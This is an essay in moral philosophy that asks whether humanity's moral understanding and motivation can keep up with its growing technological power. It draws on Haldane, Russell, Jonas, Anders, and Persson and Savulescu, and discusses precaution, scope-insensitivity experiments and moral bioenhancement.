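# Whether moral understanding can keep pace with the growing power to act

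## What it means for moral understanding to keep pace with power

The claim that moral understanding must keep pace with power is an ethical claim about agents whose abilities are growing. An agent is anything that acts on reasons or goals, whether a person, a firm, a state, humanity acting together, or an artificial system. Its power is what it can bring about, which depends on how many beings it can affect, how far away they are, how long the effects last, and whether anyone can undo them. Humanity has become far more powerful in all these respects over the past three centuries. Many people suspect that its understanding of right and wrong has improved much less, and that this gap is dangerous.

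The best-known wording of the suspicion that moral understanding lags behind power was prompted by nuclear weapons. In his *Armistice Day Address*, Omar Bradley (1948), then Chief of Staff of the United States Army, told the Boston Chamber of Commerce that theirs was a world of "nuclear giants and ethical infants". Martin Luther King (1963), in *Strength to Love*, condensed the same thought to "guided missiles and misguided men". Life Itself's *Wisdom Gap*, an online collection of such remarks, includes versions by John F. Kennedy, Barack Obama and Pope Francis.

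The Spectator (1948), a London weekly, quoted Bradley's speech three weeks after he gave it, observed that people had said similar things fairly often before, and asked where the way out was. The complaint was fair, because the aphorism doesn't specify what has fallen behind. Bradley suggested two different answers. Saying that mankind has "rejected the Sermon on the Mount" implies that people knew the teaching and turned it down, but calling them infants implies that they have yet to learn.

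### Haldane and Russell

In 1923, before nuclear weapons existed, the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane gave a talk to a Cambridge discussion club, *Daedalus; or, Science and the future*, in which he took up the objection that man armed with science is "like a baby with a box of matches". He answered, roughly, that people had only ever learned from the dangers science created. Idealists had preached against war for centuries without stopping it, but governments set up the League of Nations after chemists and aviation pioneers made war far more destructive. Haldane thought that applied science tends to magnify an injustice until ordinary people can no longer bear it and end it. He accepted that this process might take another world war or two. If such a war ruined the chance of a world government, he thought mankind would probably have to wait a couple of thousand years for another chance, a delay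 he considered negligible to a student of geology.

Haldane's second argument matters more for ethics. Aristotle described the moral virtues as means between two extremes. They are therefore matters of quantity, and a change in the scale of human power can turn a good act into a bad one. Resignation in the face of an epidemic was a religious virtue when nobody could do anything about epidemics, but it became an offence once people understood hygiene. Patriotism was a finer thing before modern armaments. If this is right, a morality that doesn't change gets worse as human power grows. Haldane called the future hopeful only if mankind "can adjust its morality to its powers".

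Bertrand Russell (1924), in *Icarus or The Future of Science*, also feared that power would outgrow morality, and he doubted that this could be remedied. He compared human rivalry to the hunger of dogs. Wolves need a fierce hunger because food is hard to come by, but dogs inherited it and overeat because they have plenty of food. Science, Russell argued, has likewise given people far more power to indulge their rivalry and has done nothing to reduce it. He thought people lacked kindliness, and that any plan to supply it would depend on people who already had it. In his example, physiologists who discovered a substance that produces benevolence could kidnap the world's rulers and inject them all on the same day, but only physiologists who were already benevolent would take the trouble. The others would win titles and fortunes by injecting ferocity into army recruits.

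Bradley's speech, given a quarter of a century after Haldane made his prediction, gives some indication of how it was faring. The second war had come, and the nations had founded a second world body at San Francisco. Three years later, Bradley described fear and suspicion throughout it. Each world war had led to a new institution, but not obviously to the morality needed to run it, and to that extent events supported Russell. But Russell had made his case easier by setting aside at the start the ways science changes people's outlook, as opposed to their power to get what they want, and Haldane was talking about their outlook. The political scientist Charles Rubin (2005), in *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited*, attributes the omission to Russell's belief that instinct prevails whatever the philosophy of the day.

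### Four things that can lag

The two men also had different failings in mind. For example, a company's new pesticide might save harvests but also persist in the soil, wash into a river and slowly poison the people who eat the fish forty miles downstream. The director who approves its sale can go wrong in several ways.

She may lack foresight. She knows that poisoning strangers for profit is wrong, can explain why, and would cancel the sale at once if she knew the harm it would do. But nobody has tested how the compound behaves after five years in the ground, so she goes ahead with the sale and the villagers fall ill, even though her ethics are sound. The philosophers Günther Anders and Hans Jonas made this gap between what people can do and what they can foresee or imagine a central theme of their work on technology.

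Even with the toxicology report, the director may lack moral knowledge, which is knowing that something is right or wrong. She reads the figures correctly but approves the sale because the villagers are foreigners and she sincerely believes that the health of foreigners is no concern of hers. Further tests on the fish will not give her the moral knowledge she lacks.

Moral understanding means grasping why something is right or wrong well enough to judge new cases. Suppose the director knows the sale is wrong because an adviser she has good reason to trust has told her so, and she cancels it. A year later her chemists bring her a different compound, which will harm no one alive today but will leave the soil barren in eighty years. The adviser has retired, and the director has no idea how to judge this compound, because she knew that the first sale was wrong but didn't understand why.

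The failure may instead lie in moral motivation, which means being moved to do what one judges right. In this case she has the data, knows that the sale is wrong and can explain why, but signs because her bonus depends on it.

Somebody who does not know that the sale is wrong can hardly understand why it is, so a gap in moral knowledge normally brings a gap in understanding with it. But a person can know that something is wrong without understanding why, as the director with the trusted adviser shows, so understanding is the more demanding standard. Russell and Haldane could easily both be right, because they describe different failings. Russell's complaint is almost entirely about motivation. Haldane's examples of the epidemic and of patriotism are about knowledge and understanding, since the people in them are decent and well-meaning but keep applying a verdict that is no longer correct.

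### Hills on understanding why

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills explains moral understanding through a set of abilities, and much of the later literature starts from her account. A director who understands why selling the pesticide is wrong can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can conclude that the sale is wrong from the fact that the pesticide will poison people who never agreed to the risk. If told only that the sale is wrong, she can identify the poisoning as the reason. She can also make both kinds of inference in similar but not identical cases.

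Growing power calls on the abilities that carry over to similar cases, because a new power, more or less by definition, creates cases that nobody has yet judged. Moral knowledge can pass from one person to another by testimony, as it does when the director believes what the adviser tells her. Hills holds that understanding is harder to pass on, and that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass", while others merely have access to one. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, connects this with Aristotle's picture of the good person as a carpenter's rule for measuring what is true in each set of circumstances. The first people to hold a new power cannot consult anyone who has held it before. They can consult someone with good judgement about similar cases, but then that person needs the understanding, though it does not follow that everybody does.

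How quickly moral understanding could spread depends on how people can acquire it. Michel Croce's *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity* (2019) describes a disagreement among philosophers about whether people can acquire moral understanding through testimony at all, and whether having it requires skill in moral reasoning. If testimony is enough, a few people who see a problem clearly could help others understand it fairly quickly; otherwise, each person has to work through some of the problem again.

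Paulina Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, replies to Hills that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that a list of abilities to explain and infer misses what people learn by living through something. This disagreement matters less to the comparison with power than one might expect, because even on Sliwa's view, having one correct verdict differs from having a general ability to reach correct verdicts, and new powers test the general ability.

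### Wrong acts, mistaken beliefs and better conduct

An act can be wrong even if the agent does not believe it is. The director who thinks foreigners do not matter does wrong with a clear conscience. People can also mistake a harmless act for a wrong one, as a colleague would if she refused to sell a harmless fertiliser because she believed that all interference with soil is sinful. Philosophers disagree about whether the director with no toxicology report acts wrongly, though they agree that the villagers are just as ill either way. Some hold that she does wrong but is not to blame for it, and others that the rightness of an act depends on the evidence the agent had.

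When judging how well a society is doing, it matters whether people recognise the wrongs they commit. Guilt, confession and public scandal are signs of acts that people believe are wrong, but they are poor signs of wrongs that nobody recognises. A powerful agent with mistaken beliefs and a clear conscience may do more damage than one that knows it is misbehaving.

Moral progress, meaning change for the better, likewise needs a label each time the term is used, because it can be progress in belief, understanding or conduct. The company's managers make progress in belief when they come to think, correctly, that poisoning people abroad is wrong. They make progress in understanding when they also see what is wrong about the barren soil. They make progress in conduct when the poisoning stops. Conduct can improve without anyone's moral views changing, because the state imposes a fine or a cheaper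 and safer compound comes on the market.

Conduct can improve without any improvement in moral understanding. Russell tells a story, whose source he could not remember, about early Quaker shopkeepers who refused to haggle because they held it to be a lie to ask more than they would take. Customers found fixed prices so convenient that the Quakers grew rich. Russell remarks that any shopkeeper could have adopted the same policy out of shrewdness, but none was shrewd enough. If others had done so, only their conduct would have improved. Haldane's League of Nations seems similar. Governments that give up war because the next one would kill them have improved their conduct, but they may understand what is wrong with war no better than before.

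### What would count as an advance

Keeping pace has to mean more than coming to approve of whatever one is able to do. Haldane's phrase about adjusting morality to powers misses this distinction, as his own lecture shows. Much of the lecture is an essay by an imagined undergraduate writing 150 years in the future. By then most children in Britain grow outside the womb, and society selects a small and supposedly superior share of adults to be the parents of the next generation. The student reports that fierce opposition has passed, and he is content with the result. Morality in his world has adjusted completely to the new power, and most present-day readers will think it adjusted for the worse. Rubin argues that without a standard independent of what people have got used to, Haldane has no grounds for calling such a change progress.

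What counts as an advance in moral understanding depends partly on what moral truth is. Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so an advance in moral belief is something like a discovery, and a whole society can be mistaken. Constructivists think moral truths are whatever a suitable procedure would yield, such as the principles that informed people would accept on fair terms, and that moral views advance by coming closer to that result. Relativists think a moral claim is true or false only relative to a culture or an outlook. On their view, a culture can advance by applying its own standards more consistently or living up to them better, but there is no neutral standard for ranking its code above another. Constructivism and relativism, as described here, are both forms of moral anti-realism. Philosophers disagree about whether the record of moral change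 favours realism over its rivals.

Each of these views leaves reason to worry about power, though the last leaves less. A relativist can still say that a culture's code gives no guidance on soil that will fail in eighty years, and that its members would want guidance if they noticed, but she cannot say that the student's society went wrong by abandoning our code.

### Must it grow, and can it?

"Keeping pace" covers two questions: whether moral understanding must grow as power does if we are to avoid disaster or serious wrong, and whether it can.

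King (1964), in his *Nobel Peace Prize Lecture*, argued that greater material power means greater peril without "proportionate growth of the soul". "Proportionate" can be given a fairly exact sense. If an agent gets one large decision in a hundred morally wrong, and each mistake harms a thousand people, it harms ten people per decision on average. If its power grows until each mistake harms a hundred thousand, it has to cut its mistakes to one in ten thousand decisions to keep the same average. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in a passage that Life Itself reprints, made the same point about the past, writing that "human impotence has shielded us from the full destructive impact of human folly".

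But the sum leaves out the good decisions, whose benefits also grow with power. As Russell said, if the purposes of the powerful are good, then more power is a gain. If the error rate stays fixed and benefits and harms grow in proportion, the ratio of good to harm stays the same, and it is not obvious why understanding would have to improve. The claim that it must improve therefore needs a further reason. One possible reason is that some mistakes are irreversible, so later good decisions cannot make up for them. Another, from Haldane, is that new powers make old moral verdicts wrong, so the error rate rises unless people revise those verdicts.

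Even then, not every agent that holds power needs moral understanding. An inspector with the authority to stop the sale protects the villagers from a director who understands nothing, as long as someone understood enough to write the inspector's rules.

Haldane thought danger would force moral understanding to grow fast enough, while Russell saw no way into his circle of kindliness. Bradley, despite his talk of infants, did not rely on their growing up in time. His speech defends the American offer to put atomic energy under the United Nations, with inspectors free to go anywhere in the world. Such a scheme limits what any one nation can do with the bomb, and it could work without people becoming wiser, if they could be persuaded to agree to it. Bradley told his audience that the offer had been declined.

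## Why greater power calls for more foresight and imagination

Haldane thought that a new power could make an old moral verdict wrong. The philosopher Hans Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, went further and argued that modern technology had changed human action so deeply that it needed a new kind of ethics. He developed the argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, a book published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984.

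### From near effects to distant ones

Jonas begins with the assumptions of earlier moral thinkers that the human condition was fixed, that people could readily work out from it what was good for human beings, and that human action did not reach very far. He finds this outlook in the chorus of Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness, where man ploughs the earth year after year without exhausting it and nets the fish of a sea that never runs out. If people could not do nature lasting damage, they needed skill in dealing with it but hardly any morality. Morality governed how people treated one another, and mostly those they might meet, as in "Love thy neighbor as thyself," which is about somebody alive now and within reach.

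This kind of ethics requires little expert knowledge. Kant held that people of ordinary intelligence could work out how to be honest and good, even if they knew little of the world. Nobody blamed careful, well-meaning people for harm their acts caused long afterwards. Jonas thinks this was fair, because people with little power to cause distant effects did not need to foresee them.

He argues that modern technology ended that arrangement. Its effects reach other continents and later generations, and many of them are irreversible. They also accumulate. Spraying one field does little to a river, but forty years of spraying change the river so much that whoever has to decide next can learn little from the experience of those who sprayed first.

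Jonas concludes that people now have a duty to know as much about the consequences of their acts as the scale of those acts demands. He would say that ignorance does not excuse the director with no toxicology report, who seemed to lack only foresight, because anyone with the power to poison a river for decades has a moral duty to find out the consequences.

Nobody can fully carry out this duty, however, because our ability to predict what a technology will do lags behind our ability to build it. A chemist may make a new compound in a week, but learning its long-term effects takes years. So Jonas adds a duty to recognise one's own ignorance, and to hold back where the unknown consequences could be extreme. He calls this restraint "the second best to the possession of wisdom itself". This reasoning assumes that holding back is safer, which is the assumption critics of precaution have attacked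 most.

Jonas thinks that power has outgrown judgement as well as foresight, so better forecasts would solve only part of the problem. His example is a biology that could slow ageing indefinitely. Longer lives would mean fewer births and a smaller share of young people, and if nobody died, nobody could be born. Someone who foresaw all this correctly would still have to decide whether such a world was better than ours. Earlier moralists offer little help, because no one had ever been able to choose how long human beings live. Jonas raises similar questions about drugs that make schoolchildren want to learn, electrodes that calm aggression, and the genetic redesign of descendants.

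He also thinks that the science behind these powers has weakened belief in the norms people need to control them. Scientists learned to describe nature, and then human beings, as if they contained no values. People still feel that some things are wrong, but they trust the feeling less once they hear that it has no foundation. "We need wisdom most when we believe in it least," he writes, and he admits that he is stuck at this point. He wonders whether any ethics can restrain such powers without a sense of the sacred, but since nobody can create religious faith on demand, he relies on reason instead.

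This is a historical claim, and Jonas offers little evidence for it. A picture of nature without values is a serious problem for Jonas, who hopes to find values in nature, but much less of a problem for a constructivist, who does not look for them there. In his later book, Jonas also relies on ecologists' forecasts to show people what they ought to protect, so even on his account science does more than dissolve norms.

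### The imperative and its foundation

Kant's categorical imperative requires people to act only in ways they could consistently will everybody to adopt. Jonas points out that a person can, without contradicting herself, will the end of humanity or the happiness of people now alive at the expense of everyone later. He therefore proposes a new imperative, which he puts most plainly as "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." Another version requires that the life which continues be genuinely human, so the bare survival of a drugged and docile population would not satisfy it. He addresses the imperative to governments more than to individuals, because few private choices have effects on that scale. But "the non-existent has no lobby," as he puts it, and governments answer to the living.

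In the essay, Jonas justifies the imperative only by saying that its foundation must be metaphysical. In the book, he starts from an axiom that a world containing purposes is better than one without them. The political theorist Nathan Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, points to an endnote in which Jonas concedes that this axiom exploits a preference people already have for one of two logically possible alternatives. The axiom gives anyone who lacks that preference no reason to accept the imperative. This may not matter much in practice, since hardly anyone lacks it, and people who dislike metaphysics can accept the imperative because they care about their descendants.

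### The heuristics of fear

In the essay, Jonas doubted that fear could protect people from distant dangers, because people fear what is about to hit them and the early steps towards a distant disaster usually look harmless. By 1979 he had decided that people could cultivate the right kind of fear. In passages that Dinneen quotes, Jonas describes a duty to use the best available science to imagine the remote effects of technology, and a further duty to let oneself be moved by those effects, although one will not live to see them.

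He called this method the "heuristics of fear", a heuristic being an aid to discovery. He thought people often find out what they value only when they see it threatened. One of his examples is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. A reader who recoils from its contented, conditioned citizens learns something about what she thinks a human life requires, even if no such society ever exists.

But recoil can mislead. The people in Haldane's imagined future had also recoiled at first from growing children outside the womb, and then got used to it. Fear shows people what they are attached to, but they need further argument to show that the attachment is right. Jonas granted something like this. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) notes that he called fear an extremely useful first word in the search for the good, though surely not the last. He wanted fear to balance hope without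 paralysing anyone.

Jonas concluded that, in making decisions, people should give a forecast of disaster priority over a forecast of benefit. He argued that nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. He added that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it, so it would be unjust to mock the alarmists when things turn out well. That is reasonable, but it makes it hard to learn from how the rule works out, because in hindsight an averted disaster can look just like one that was never going to happen.

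### Doing nothing also has a worst case

Dinneen reports that scholars generally credit Jonas with laying the foundations of the precautionary principle, the idea in environmental law that regulators should act against a danger before anyone has proved it. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) accepts a weak version, which holds that scientific doubt is no excuse for doing nothing. He criticizes a strong version that demands strict regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

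Sunstein argues that this version forbids every option, including inaction. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal, which is also dangerous. Long trials keep harmful drugs off the market, but patients die waiting for useful ones. A ban on genetically modified crops may prevent ecological damage but also deprive hungry people of cheap food. He suggests that the principle seems to offer clear guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest. They mind losses more than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and overrate dangers that come easily to mind. Jonas's advice to dwell on a vivid imagined catastrophe is likely to make people overrate that danger for the same reason.

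Jonas can answer that his rule is much narrower than the one Sunstein attacks, since it covers only gambles with humanity as a whole. It does not cover traces of arsenic in drinking water, another of Sunstein's examples. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has defended a similarly restricted form of precaution. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) examines it in detail. Gardiner imagines a choice between two options. If you take A, you will either receive $100 or be shot; if you take B, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Nobody can tell you the probabilities. B looks sensible because it rules out being shot, and the most you can lose by choosing it is $100 and a slap on the wrist. Following John Rawls, Gardiner holds that people should avoid the worst outcome when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they give up,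 and could not accept the worst outcome. The threat must also be credible.

Sunstein grants that the reasoning works where the conditions hold, but he thinks they rarely do in real disputes, because people usually care a lot about what they would give up. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions as fast as possible would raise energy prices and probably poverty. Ruling out the worst harms from artificial intelligence would mean losing large gains in health and safety. Regulators are also rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities, and can often say that a risk lies between, for instance, 1 and 5 per cent. But Sunstein defends Gardiner against the common objection that only someone infinitely averse to risk would always avoid the worst case, because the objection depends on knowing the probabilities and Gardiner is discussing cases where they are unknown.

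Sunstein and Jonas are closer than they first appear on the dangers that worried Jonas most. Sunstein would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. By that test, preventing human extinction would justify considerable sacrifices. He had already accepted precautions against possible catastrophes in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), partly because politicians put off measures that cost money now but bring benefits only in the distant future.

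They still differ when humanity is at stake on both sides. A technology might carry a small chance of destroying civilisation and also be the best protection against another danger that could. Jonas's rule doesn't settle such a case, and the people deciding would have to estimate probabilities, however roughly. His mention of humanity's "essence" also makes the rule broader than it looks. He feared that indefinitely long lives might damage something essential to being human, but a person dying at sixty may reasonably think the disaster is refusing to extend life.

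### Who would enforce restraint?

Elected governments may never restrain themselves if the unborn have no votes and the living dislike austerity. In his 1979 book, Jonas considered whether a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights" might do better, and whether its rulers would have to use Plato's noble lie, a falsehood told for the public good. The political scientist Kerry Whiteside, one of the critics whom Dinneen answers, objects that Jonas relies on sciences most citizens cannot follow, and so arrives at ecological authoritarianism. Whiteside adds that Jonas compared real democracies with an idealised communism.

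Dinneen replies that Jonas did discuss actual communist states, and that his remarks on tyranny are an exercise in the heuristics of fear. On this reading, Jonas describes the government people may get after ruining their environment so that they will choose restraint while they are still free to do so. Franzini Tibaldeo also reads the remarks as a provocation, meant to show something to avoid at all costs. This is a plausible reading of Jonas's intentions, though he also wrote that the solution should come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary".

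A better argument against the tyrant comes from Jonas's own account of ignorance. If nobody can foresee the remote effects of technology, the tyrant cannot either, and his unchecked power would make his mistakes larger and harder to undo.

### Anders and the Promethean gap

The people who built the hydrogen bomb knew fairly well what it would do and built it anyway, unlike the director with no toxicology report, who does not know what her pesticide will do. Günther Anders, a German-Jewish philosopher and campaigner against nuclear weapons, made the bomb's builders the central case of a 1956 book. Christopher John Müller's English translation, *The Obsolescence of the Human*, appeared in 2025. Jason Dawsey (2026) sets out the book's main ideas in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, an essay for a socialist magazine.

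Anders named the "Promethean gap" after the Titan who gave fire to humanity. He thought that some human faculties have much greater capacity than others. People can make things whose effects they cannot adequately imagine, know facts that leave their conscience unmoved, and do things for which they cannot feel enough. A crew can kill hundreds of thousands of people with a bomb, but nobody can mourn that many or feel remorse in proportion. Anders added a gap between machines and the human bodies that have to keep up with them. Dawsey quotes him as holding that "nobody is immune", whatever their rank.

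More research would do little to close this gap, since the facts are already available. Anders and Jonas both ask people to enlarge their imagination, Jonas so that they can picture consequences they cannot yet predict, and Anders so that they can take in consequences they can already calculate.

### Experiments on large numbers

Economists and psychologists have tested something close to Anders's claim that feeling falls behind the scale of what people do. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, asked three groups how much they would pay for nets over oil ponds where migrating birds were drowning. They told one group that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*,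 suggested that people picture one bird soaked in oil and decide how much to offer based on that image, which is the same however many birds there are.

The economist Michael Hanemann (1994), in *Valuing the Environment Through Contingent Valuation*, pointed out a flaw in the design: participants had also read that the birds made up much less than 1 per cent of the population, less than 1 per cent, or about 2 per cent, depending on the version. Anyone who cared mainly about the survival of the species had good reason to give much the same answer in each case. Richard Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, listed many other surveys in which people did offer more for larger benefits. We also shouldn't expect offers to rise in proportion to the number of birds, because someone who would pay $80 for 2,000 birds would then have to pay $8,000 for 200,000.

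Personal budgets matter less when people are spending somebody else's money. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked participants how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000, about eleven times as many, when it threatened 290,000. Participants seem to have judged the institute by the share of threatened people it saved, although each patient had just as much to lose in both cases.

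Research on single victims has held up less well. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, found that people gave an average of $2.38 out of $5 after reading about one hungry girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the comparison with hypothetical donations and found no difference between the amounts given for one child and for millions. This need not mean that participants were indifferent to numbers, since a few dollars buy the same amount of food either way.

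The grant experiment is the best support for Anders here, but it supports only part of his claim. It suggests that people's sense of how much a benefit matters poorly tracks the number of lives involved, but it does not show that they cannot correct for this. An official who cannot feel a hundred times worse about a hundred times as many deaths can still multiply by a hundred, and a rule can require her to do so. Anders would probably answer that the designers of the bomb could do the same arithmetic and still built it.

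### Human nature or economic arrangements?

Dawsey doubts that the gap is part of human nature. Anders traced it to the way human beings are made and blamed mechanisation for its growth, and he thought it absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. Dawsey asks where competition, profit and the interests of capital fit into this account, since they shape the technologies people build. He also asks which social force could resist if the failure is universal. His questions suggest that Anders mistook the effects of an economic system for a defect of the species.

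The bomb is a difficult case for this objection, because the Soviet Union built one too, without private capital. Competition between states can apparently have the effect that Dawsey attributes to competition between firms. His point is stronger for the pesticide. Limited imagination may explain why the director feels much the same about two hundred poisoned villagers as about two thousand. It does not explain why the decision is hers, why her bonus depends on the sale, or why the villagers have no say in it, all of which a company could change without anyone's imagination improving.

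## Whether human moral motives lag behind human power

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that growing power increases harm more than good. They made this case in a 2008 article, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, and a 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*. Like Russell, they think the main failing is in motivation, because people often know what is right but act instead out of selfishness, favouritism or fear of outsiders.

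Persson and Savulescu (2011) restate the argument in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*. Human moral dispositions developed in small groups where everybody knew each other and tools affected only the immediate surroundings and the near future. Doing harm is easier than doing an equal amount of good, and science keeps giving more people the means to do mass harm. A few states acquired such means with nuclear weapons, and perhaps millions of people will acquire them this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. Among so many people, a few will want to use them. Human motives therefore have to improve, and if education cannot improve them enough, people should look for drugs or genetic changes that can. Persson and Savulescu call this moral bioenhancement.

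Only the last step requires any biology. Someone could accept everything before it and still prefer Bradley's inspectors to a change in human nature.

### Morals for small groups

In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) say they think evolution left people caring about their kin, who share their genes, and about those they meet and cooperate with every day. People feel strong but brief compassion for anyone suffering in front of them, and very little for strangers far away. Ancestors who trusted every stranger would have been easy to exploit. Persson and Savulescu think people also care more about the near future than the distant one, even when both are equally certain, and that their sympathy hardly grows with the number of people who need it.

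People also don't feel very responsible for harm they cause together. If hundreds of people each cross a lawn now and then, the grass dies, but nobody feels that they killed it. Persson and Savulescu think most people feel much the same about their part in climate change.

The evolutionary explanation is partly conjecture, but the argument doesn't depend much on it. If people do care little about distant strangers, that is a problem whatever the cause. The cause matters more for the remedy, because Persson and Savulescu infer from it that biomedical means could change these dispositions. They also cite similarities between identical twins, and research by the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen suggesting that women are on average more empathetic than men. This difference is weak evidence on its own, since people also raise girls and boys differently.

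### Is it easier to harm than to benefit?

Persson and Savulescu point out that most of their readers could drive a car into a crowd on any day, but very few will ever get the chance to save as many lives at once. That chance arises only when someone comes across that many people in danger and is able to help them.

Their more general explanation is that a human life depends on countless conditions. Removing any one of them ends it, but sustaining it requires keeping nearly all of them in place. They argue that this would make killing a greater harm than rescue is a benefit even if both were equally easy. A killer takes away the victim's whole future, but a rescuer supplies only one of the many things that future depends on, and so cannot claim credit for all of it.

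This last argument seems inconsistent with their definition of a benefit, which is making somebody better off than they would have been without the action. If somebody rescues a woman who would have drowned today and she lives another forty years, the rescuer has made her better off by forty years of life, exactly what a murderer would have taken from her. The comparison of opportunities is more convincing.

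In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the bioethicist John Harris rejects the asymmetry altogether. He takes up an example from the 2008 article, the student who shot 32 people dead at Virginia Tech in a couple of minutes. Persson and Savulescu had claimed that it is almost never possible to save that many people in the same time. Harris replies that a passenger on a flight to Detroit in 2009 did so when he overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb with 290 people on board. He adds that it would take only a few minutes to give 32 queuing children a polio vaccine on sugar lumps. The vaccine took years to develop, but Harris points out that the semi-automatic handgun took centuries.

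Harris's strongest example is smallpox, which killed 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century and has killed nobody since its eradication. A permanent cure saves lives every year, so it may eventually save more people than the disease ever killed.

Persson and Savulescu answer that they never denied that people can do enormous good. The World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox took ten years, and it had to reach every country, including the worst governed. Someone who released a stolen strain at the world's main airports could start a pandemic much faster. Spreading the disease also takes less knowledge than preventing it, as English settlers showed when they handed out infected blankets. And even if smallpox were as easy to stop as to spread, a killer could choose another weapon. Persson and Savulescu mention Ebola, for which the vaccine at the time had to be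 given within half an hour of exposure. That example is now a weaker objection to Harris, because in 2019 regulators approved a vaccine that people can take well before exposure.

Both sides have a point, because they are comparing different things. A person acting alone probably has more opportunities to do great harm than great good. But the ease of an act is a poor predictor of how often people will do it. Almost no one who could drive into a crowd does, and thousands of people worked together for years to end smallpox.

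The asymmetry between the power to harm and the power to benefit is clearest when the harm is permanent. Persson and Savulescu use the term "Ultimate Harm" for making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Harris objects that anybody who kills the owner of a doomsday machine saves the world just as quickly as the owner could have destroyed it. They reply that the rescue lasts only until the next madman or asteroid, whereas the owner needs to succeed only once. No act can protect the future as permanently as extinction would end it, so in this case, at least, the power to harm is greater.

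### The arithmetic of many actors

Why should it matter that more people have the means, if hardly any of them want to use them? Suppose each capable person has a small chance, *p*, of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that a particular person does not is 1 − *p*. If there are *N* such people and they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

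1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Let *p* be one in a million. With 1,000 capable people, the risk is about 0.1 per cent a year, or a little under 10 per cent over a century. With a million capable people, it is about 63 per cent a year. Nobody has become any worse, but the average person would have to become a thousand times less dangerous to bring the annual risk back to 0.1 per cent.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones. The formula also leaves out a good deal, including the fact that capable people do not act independently. Ten members of a sect who plan an attack together are more like one actor than ten, and an attack that inspires imitators may be followed by several more. For a given average risk, such bunching usually means fewer years with any attack, but more harm in the years that have one.

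Defences matter even more. To cause a catastrophe, a person has to want to, try to, and succeed. Police work, controls on dangerous materials, and vaccines can reduce *p* without improving anyone's motives, and if they reduce it as fast as *N* grows, the risk stays about the same. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge something similar in ordinary life, where laws and security measures discourage pilots, doctors and chefs from abusing their power over hundreds of lives. Such measures are much less certain to work as well against a million people with the means to make a plague.

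People who mean no harm can also cause catastrophes. Harris borrows the astronomer Martin Rees's worry that a global village will have its global village idiots. A laboratory accident counts towards *p* just as an attack does, and making the technician more altruistic may not make her more competent. Persson and Savulescu agree, and say they claimed only that better motives are necessary to remove the danger, not sufficient.

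Traditional means may also have achieved more than Persson and Savulescu allow. They quote Steven Pinker's estimate that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had killed the same share of the population as war does in a typical tribal society. If that is right, violence became about twenty times rarer without biomedical enhancement. They reply that weapons have become deadlier in the meantime, so a single outbreak could now undo the gain, and they are right that a twentyfold improvement falls well short of a thousandfold one.

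### Better motives or better reasoning?

Harris thinks the best way to improve conduct is to improve thinking. A racist usually holds false beliefs about the people he dislikes, or generalises recklessly from a few cases, and education can correct both. Education, public disapproval and law have greatly reduced racism over the past hundred years. Persson and Savulescu cited research suggesting that people automatically register the race of everyone they meet. Harris answers that if everybody does this and only a minority are virulent racists, the tendency can't be very powerful.

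Persson and Savulescu accept that learning the facts weakens racism, but they suspect that much of the remaining racism is hidden and breaks out when resources run short. They give the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s as examples. They also argue against Harris by citing his own remark that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. More knowledge won't obviously help a person who already knows what she ought to do and fails to do it.

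By 2016, the two sides had come closer together. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) say that sympathy is often misdirected and that people need sound judgement to direct it. They use "a stronger capacity for sympathy" to mean feeling more sympathy in response to good reasons. This is sensible, but it makes the remedy depend on moral understanding as well as motivation. A drug that made people more devoted to doing what they believed was right would make a sincere fanatic more dangerous. For example, the pesticide director who believes that foreigners don't matter would sign the sale with more conviction.

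Harris's other main objection is that people who could not choose evil could not be good either, because there is no virtue in doing what you must. He takes it from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall."

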